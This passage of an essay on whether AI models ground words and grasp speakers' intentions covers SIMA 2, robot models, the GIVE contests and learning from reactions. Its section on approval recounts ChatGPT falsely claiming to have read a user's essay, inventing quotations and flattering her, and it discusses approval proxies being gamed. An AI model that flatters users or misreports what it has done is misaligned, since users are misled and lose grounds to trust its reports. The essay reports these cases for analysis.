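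SIMA 2's response to other languages is more informative about words. All its training on games used English, but it also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, and it took an axe emoji and a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. Gemini had already learned how French relates to English, so once training had connected English words to actions in the games, the French words were connected to those actions too. This fits Michael's view of the octopus that comes ashore.

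Action also depends on what a model has learned from text and images. *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (DoNews, 2026) describes a robot model that researchers at Nanyang Technological University and two companies released in November 2026. When they tuned it on robot data alone, it lost its ability to understand and produce text, and it succeeded in 10.7 per cent of attempts in a test with randomised scenes. It kept that ability and succeeded in 69.4 per cent of attempts when they mixed in data that exercised its general understanding.

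### Is an imitated movement one more string?

The format of a model's output can't settle whether its words are connected to the world. SIMA 2 writes its actions as text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements, so a critic could say that it still only predicts strings, as the octopus did. NEO-VLA produces continuous movements instead, and Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a robot model that starts with action tokens and later switches to continuous control. It would be strange if the switch alone connected that model's words to the world.

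Imitation is a more serious problem. As the SIMA Team note, current vision-language-action models learn from demonstrations. For example, a person guides a robot to the coconut, and training moves the model's predictions closer to the recorded movements. The model does not act during this training, so it can't learn that a movement it predicted would have knocked the coconut off the table. A predicted grip that differs from the recorded one counts as an error even if it would have worked equally well.

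A demonstration is like a caption in that a person has supplied the right answer for a given scene. This weakens the case for RT-2. Coelho Mollo and Millière assume that training keeps internal states because they contribute to physical success, but in imitation, success matters only indirectly, through the people who gave the demonstrations. Even so, the recorded movements had to work on a real coconut, and the octopus never had evidence of that kind.

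Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcomes of its own attempts, addresses the objection more directly. After the imitation stage, the SIMA Team rewarded SIMA 2 for succeeding at tasks that a program could check. They also let it practise a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was new to it. A Gemini model scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts. After several rounds it scored above 50, the threshold for success, across the whole set, and it outscored human players on some tasks. However, the reward in ASKA depended on the Gemini model's judgement of the videos.

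Success also doesn't establish what a model has learned. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, point out that a robot may obey "Pick up the red mug" by relying on an incidental cue. If a coconut was the only round brown object in every training kitchen, the robot may have connected "coconut" with anything round and brown. Quigley and Maynard propose testing new combinations of familiar words, and switching off an internal mechanism to see whether performance suffers. Their toy agent interpreted single words accurately but failed on a combination they had left out of its training.

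Such tests can show that a mechanism currently contributes to success. Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition also requires that training kept the mechanism because of that contribution. Quigley and Maynard could not confirm this even for their toy agent. For RT-2, it is plausible but unproved.

### Fetching the coconut and knowing why

Suppose a robot passes all these tests and reliably brings the coconut. The speaker may want to drink from it, load a catapult with it or throw it at a bear, and a speaker who wants to drink might prefer it opened first. If the reward depends only on whether the coconut arrives, it is the same in all three cases. The robot then has reason to learn what the sentence asks for, which is the sentence's standing meaning applied to this kitchen, but no reason to learn what the speaker wants the coconut for.

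SIMA 2's training data show how easily the purpose of an action can be lost. The SIMA Team recorded some players who played freely and described their actions afterwards. The team acknowledge that these descriptions have no causal tie to what the player intended at the time. They therefore also recorded pairs of players, in which one watched and gave live instructions while the other controlled the game. These instructions express what a person wanted done, but the team then cut most of the recordings into short stretches with one instruction each. If a player asked for wood to build a shelter, a stretch that ends when the wood is collected leaves out the shelter.

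Code tests can capture more of what a person wants. In one part of its training, Meta's Code World Model was given a person's description of a software problem and received the full reward only if its repair passed hidden tests. A repair that didn't do what the person wanted would often fail. The tests therefore provide evidence about intent, but only about the part that somebody had already written a test for.

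An agent can also ask questions. SIMA 2 can do so when a user's request is ambiguous, and Google DeepMind (2026) tests whether the agent that directs its Gemini Robotics 2 robots calls for human help when it is uncertain. An answer could tell the agent that the coconut is for drinking, which a video of a successful delivery would not show.

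## Can a model learn what speakers intend by interacting with them?

People in conversation constantly guess what someone wants, act on the guess and see from the reaction whether it was right. The octopus could not do this while it only listened. It might be possible in situated interaction, where partners share a setting and a task and can test whether they were understood.

Interaction involves both recognising what someone else wants and speaking to achieve one's own goals. A voice-controlled lamp that responds to "lights off" recognises one kind of request but has no goals of its own.

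### Scoring a speaker by what the listener does

Koller had studied interaction for more than ten years before the octopus paper. In a series of contests called GIVE, computer programs guided people through a treasure hunt in a virtual world. *Report on the Second NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* (Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues, 2010) describes the second contest, which connected seven programs to players over the internet and recorded 1,825 games. Players had to take a trophy from a wall safe by pressing buttons in the right order, while avoiding decoy buttons and a floor tile that set off an alarm. The program had the whole layout and wrote instructions in real time. It succeeded only if the player got the trophy, so praise like the octopus's reply about the catapult would not have counted as success.

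In the second contest players moved freely, and success rates ranged from 3 to 47 per cent. Some programs in the first contest had reached about 80 per cent in some worlds, but players there moved in fixed steps, so a program could get by with instructions such as "move three steps forward". Players in the second contest rated, from −100 to 100, whether the program had helped them immediately when they were in trouble. The most successful program scored 32, and no other scored above 3. This suggests that noticing trouble matters, though seven programs are too few to prove it. Most lost or abandoned games ended near the start, so boredom may explain some of the failures.

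Koller, Garoufi and colleagues (2012), in *Enhancing Referential Success by Tracking Hearer Gaze*, used an eye tracker to detect misunderstandings earlier than a program that waits for the player to press the wrong button. After their system referred to an object, it monitored where the player looked and gave positive or negative feedback, so a player looking at the wrong button could learn of the mistake before pressing it. The system beat versions without this feedback on measures of whether players identified the right object and how confused they were. Saarland University, where Koller works, has also built a platform for similar experiments in Minecraft, where players receive building instructions as they play.

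The GIVE programs had to make themselves understood, but they did not have to work out what the player wanted, because their designers had given them their goal. The contests also tested finished programs instead of training them, so the results show which signals reveal a misunderstanding but not whether a model can learn from those signals.

### What conversation partners keep track of

Suppose A offers B some coffee and B replies, "It's late." Whether this means no depends on whether B wants to sleep or to stay awake. Schlangen (2023) uses this example in *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* to show that a listener needs a model of the speaker's beliefs and desires, as well as knowledge of the language, the world, the present situation and the conversation so far.

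As people talk, a nod or an "uh-huh" shows that the listener is following, and a question or correction repairs a misunderstanding. In this way the partners build up common ground, which is what they both know that they both know. They may settle on a private name for some object and keep using it.

Schlangen argues that most tasks in AI research require few of the skills used in conversation. In "visual dialogue", for instance, a model answers a series of questions about a picture. One side always asks and the other always answers, so the model never has to work out what its partner believes or check that an answer was understood. Tasks in which an agent follows directions through a building have the same limitation. A model can therefore train on images and actions for a long time and get almost no practice at conversation.

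Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, likewise describes communication as a joint activity in which people use language to convey and understand communicative intents. She adds that they do this even at a distance, where readers cannot ask the author what a sentence meant but still imagine the mind behind it. Machines, she says, are not designed to "jointly make meaning". That claim is about design, and it leaves open what a machine could learn if its training consisted of joint activity.

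### Agents that learn words by using them

*Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions* (Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) describes simulations of such training. In one, ten agents start without any words. In each round, two agents see the same three to ten objects, and the program tells one of them, the speaker, which object to refer to. The speaker says a word, inventing one if necessary, and the listener points to the object that fits it best. The speaker then shows the listener whether that was right. Success strengthens the word for both agents and weakens its competitors, while failure weakens the word.

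Each agent perceives an object as a list of sensor readings x_i, such as its area or its number of corners. For each sensor, a word's meaning includes a typical value μ_i, a spread σ_i and a weight ω_i. An object fits the word to the degree

fit = Σ_i (ω_i / Σ_j ω_j) · exp(−|x_i − μ_i| / σ_i)

An object fits a word well when its readings on the sensors that matter most for that word are close to the typical values. After a successful round, the agents give more weight to the sensors that best distinguished the object from the others in view. The meaning a word acquires therefore depends on what speakers needed to tell apart. After a million rounds with computer-generated shapes, the agents picked the right object in 99.65 per cent of new scenes. One agent's word "demoxu" referred to small spheres 73 per cent of the time.

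In a second simulation, a tutor asks a learner English questions about a scene, such as "How many blocks are there?" At first the learner cannot understand the question, so the tutor gives the answer, say 4. The learner then searches for a series of operations that would have produced it:

find the objects → keep the cubes → count them

This is only a guess, because if the scene also contains four red things, "keep the red things" would give the same answer. Later questions rule out wrong guesses. Once the learner has also heard "How many spheres are there?", it can extract the pattern "How many X are there?" and learn "blocks" and "spheres" separately. The learner answered almost every question correctly after about 25,000 exchanges.

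Beuls and Van Eecke call the guessing step "intention reading", a term they take from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. The learner forms and tests hypotheses, which the octopus could not do, but these hypotheses are about what the question asks, which is mostly standing meaning. The learner would do the same thing whether the tutor wanted to build a tower or to test the learner's counting. The designers also supplied concepts such as colour and operations such as counting, and decided that every utterance would be a question. Every speaker in the first simulation likewise wants the listener to pick out an object, so the listener only has to work out which one.

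### Learning from people's reactions

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model on conversations with real people playing a game. A person and the model see the same ten abstract shapes. Only the person knows which three to five are the targets, and only the model can select them. The person describes the targets in unrestricted English, which is hard because one shape might look like a bat, a lowercase "w" or a spaceship. They succeed if the model has selected exactly the targets within twenty turns.

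Chen and colleagues first tuned the model on 25 games between people. It then played about 330 games with people in each round. Afterwards the original, untuned model took the text of each conversation and classified each selection as right or wrong based on the person's later messages. "Great!" or a move to the next target counted as approval, while a correction counted against the selection. Chen and colleagues trained the playing model on the approved selections, without labels showing which shapes had been the targets.

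Over six rounds, the model's success rate rose from 31 to 82 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for pairs of people. To check whether people had just become better at describing shapes to it, Chen and colleagues brought back the original model in the last round. It won only 33 per cent of its games, so the improvement came from the training.

This is good evidence that a model can learn from reactions what speakers are referring to. Learning this way works because approval is much easier to recognise than the right shape. Someone who hears "no, not that one" knows that they have made a mistake even if they don't understand the request. The original model could already recognise such reactions, so the experiment does not show how a model might learn to recognise them.

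The range of intents was also narrow, because the speaker always wanted one of the 1,024 possible selections from ten shapes. In the octopus argument, A is chased by a bear and could want things that nobody had listed. Chen and colleagues add that their model improved only at this game and probably lost some of its other abilities.

Feedback during a task can also help. In *Yes, this Way! Learning to Ground Referring Expressions into Actions*, Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen (2023) trained an agent with a teacher that watched its actions and could comment on them. This agent did better than one that received only the initial instruction, but the teacher was a program that followed fixed rules.

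### When approval misleads

People can be satisfied with a chatbot's reply even when it has not understood them. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, recount a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and gave it a link to one. ChatGPT called the essay "a stunning piece" without retrieving it. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it said it was and quoted lines she had not written.

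The octopus did much the same when it praised A's catapult. Stone and Stojnić link such flattery to preference tuning, because raters often prefer an answer that supports a mistaken user to one that corrects the user. A model that learns from approval may learn what pleases people instead of what they want. Chen and colleagues' game limits this problem, because a player who needs particular shapes has little reason to approve of the wrong ones.

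Beuls and Van Eecke doubt that any proxy for successful communication is entirely safe from gaming. They compare using one to paying shop staff each time the door opens. The number of openings is a good measure of how busy the shop is until the staff start opening the door themselves.

One remedy is to base the reward on the outcome of a conversation. *Playpen* (2025) argues for doing this with dialogue games, in which a program checks whether the players reached their goal and no outside judge rates what they said. In a similar game in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), one model summarises a passage, another answers a question using only the summary, and the first is rewarded for the accuracy and completeness of the answer. The reward therefore favours summaries that include what the listener will need.

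Not all interactive training has this feature. In *BabyLM Turns 3*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) added an interaction track to a competition for language models that learn from limited data, and invited entries in which a model learns from a teacher. In one entry, *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a small model writes stories and a larger one scores them. The score reflects the larger model's judgment of the story, but the two models have no shared task in which one could misunderstand the other.

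Games can also test whether models build common ground. *Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding* (2025) describes games in which vision-language models have to reach a shared view of a situation by talking. The largest commercial models did rather well, while the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, struggled. Part of the commercial models' success came from describing pictures in detail. A player that describes everything at once has less need to find out what its partner has missed, so a good score may be weak evidence that it can repair misunderstandings.

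### Recognising an intent and having one

Bender (2024), in *Meaning making with artificial agents*, treats both abilities as matters of degree and judges them separately.

| System | Intent it has | Intent it can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| "No parking" sign | None; it represents the intent of the people responsible for it | None |
| Calculator | Probably only its makers' intent to give correct answers | That the user wants the value of an expression |
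| Flight-booking dialogue system | To obtain the details of a request and report matching flights | Requests within the range of actions it can take |
| Language model used as a chatbot | At most, to keep the user engaged or continue the text plausibly | None |

Language models that can use tools complicate the ranking. If the range of actions is what counts, a model that can search for flights, send email and make payments recognises more intents than the booking system does. Someone could reply that the booking system's designers matched words to actions by hand, whereas the model learned the match. But then the origin of the match would matter more than whether the traveller gets the right flight.

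The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of how well it grasps a purpose. Suppose a traveller asks for a Friday flight to Denver because of a wedding there on Saturday. If Friday is full, a helpful agent offers Thursday, while an agent with the same tools that doesn't understand why the traveller is going may offer Sunday. Stone and Stojnić similarly argue that added tools and retrieved text constrain what a model writes without improving its ability to recognise what the user needs. Tools could help indirectly, though. If the agent books the Sunday flight and the traveller cancels it at once, a model could learn from that reaction.

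### Can words mean something if nobody intends them to?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a chatbot's sentences mean nothing if it has no communicative intent. They imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. They think most people would judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention settled which meaning "bat" had, even though her listeners naturally took it the other way. They extend the point to all words, since any string of sounds could have meant something else.

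On their account, the intention need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal causes her to say "bat". They argue that a language model has no such thought, because it learns only which pieces of text follow which and encodes "bat" as the same vector in both senses.

The point about vectors holds only for the model's input. As Beuls and Van Eecke explain, current language models then represent a word by a different vector in each context. A model's internal states can therefore differ between the two meanings of "bat". This leaves open whether those states are about bats, which is the question of referential grounding. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe these models as trained purely on text, which is no longer true of most leading ones.

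Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but deny that meaning requires them. In one example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally texts it to a nurse. A nurse who carries out a test at four can fairly claim to have followed instructions, because the words had a public meaning that did not depend on what the doctor had in mind. They add that critics need this public meaning too, since nobody could call ChatGPT's claim to have read Guinzburg's essays false unless the claim meant something.

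The example shows that a sentence's meaning can differ from what its writer intended, but the doctor did intend to write an English sentence about a test. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that meaning requires at least this much intention and that a chatbot lacks it. A case that Bender mentions gives Stone and Stojnić better support. In 2024 Air Canada had to honour a bereavement-fare policy that its chatbot had produced. The text was clear enough to bind the airline, although probably nobody there had intended to offer those terms. Bender instead concludes from such cases that organisations should ask who is accountable before they let a machine write in their name.

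Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, rejects a different requirement, that words must be matched with things. He holds that words get their meaning from shared norms about their correct use. He also adds two islanders to the story, C and D, who are experts at fighting off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. After enough eavesdropping on them, the octopus could give A good advice without encountering a stick. This weakens the bear story as a test, but an octopus that repeats expert advice may still not know what A wants when her request differs from anything C and D have discussed.

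The dispute over whether a chatbot's own sentences mean anything does not settle whether it can understand what people say. Stone and Stojnić set aside what a chatbot means by its words. In Chen and colleagues' game, the model replied only with commands such as "select F". It could pick the shape a person had in mind whether or not its command meant anything.
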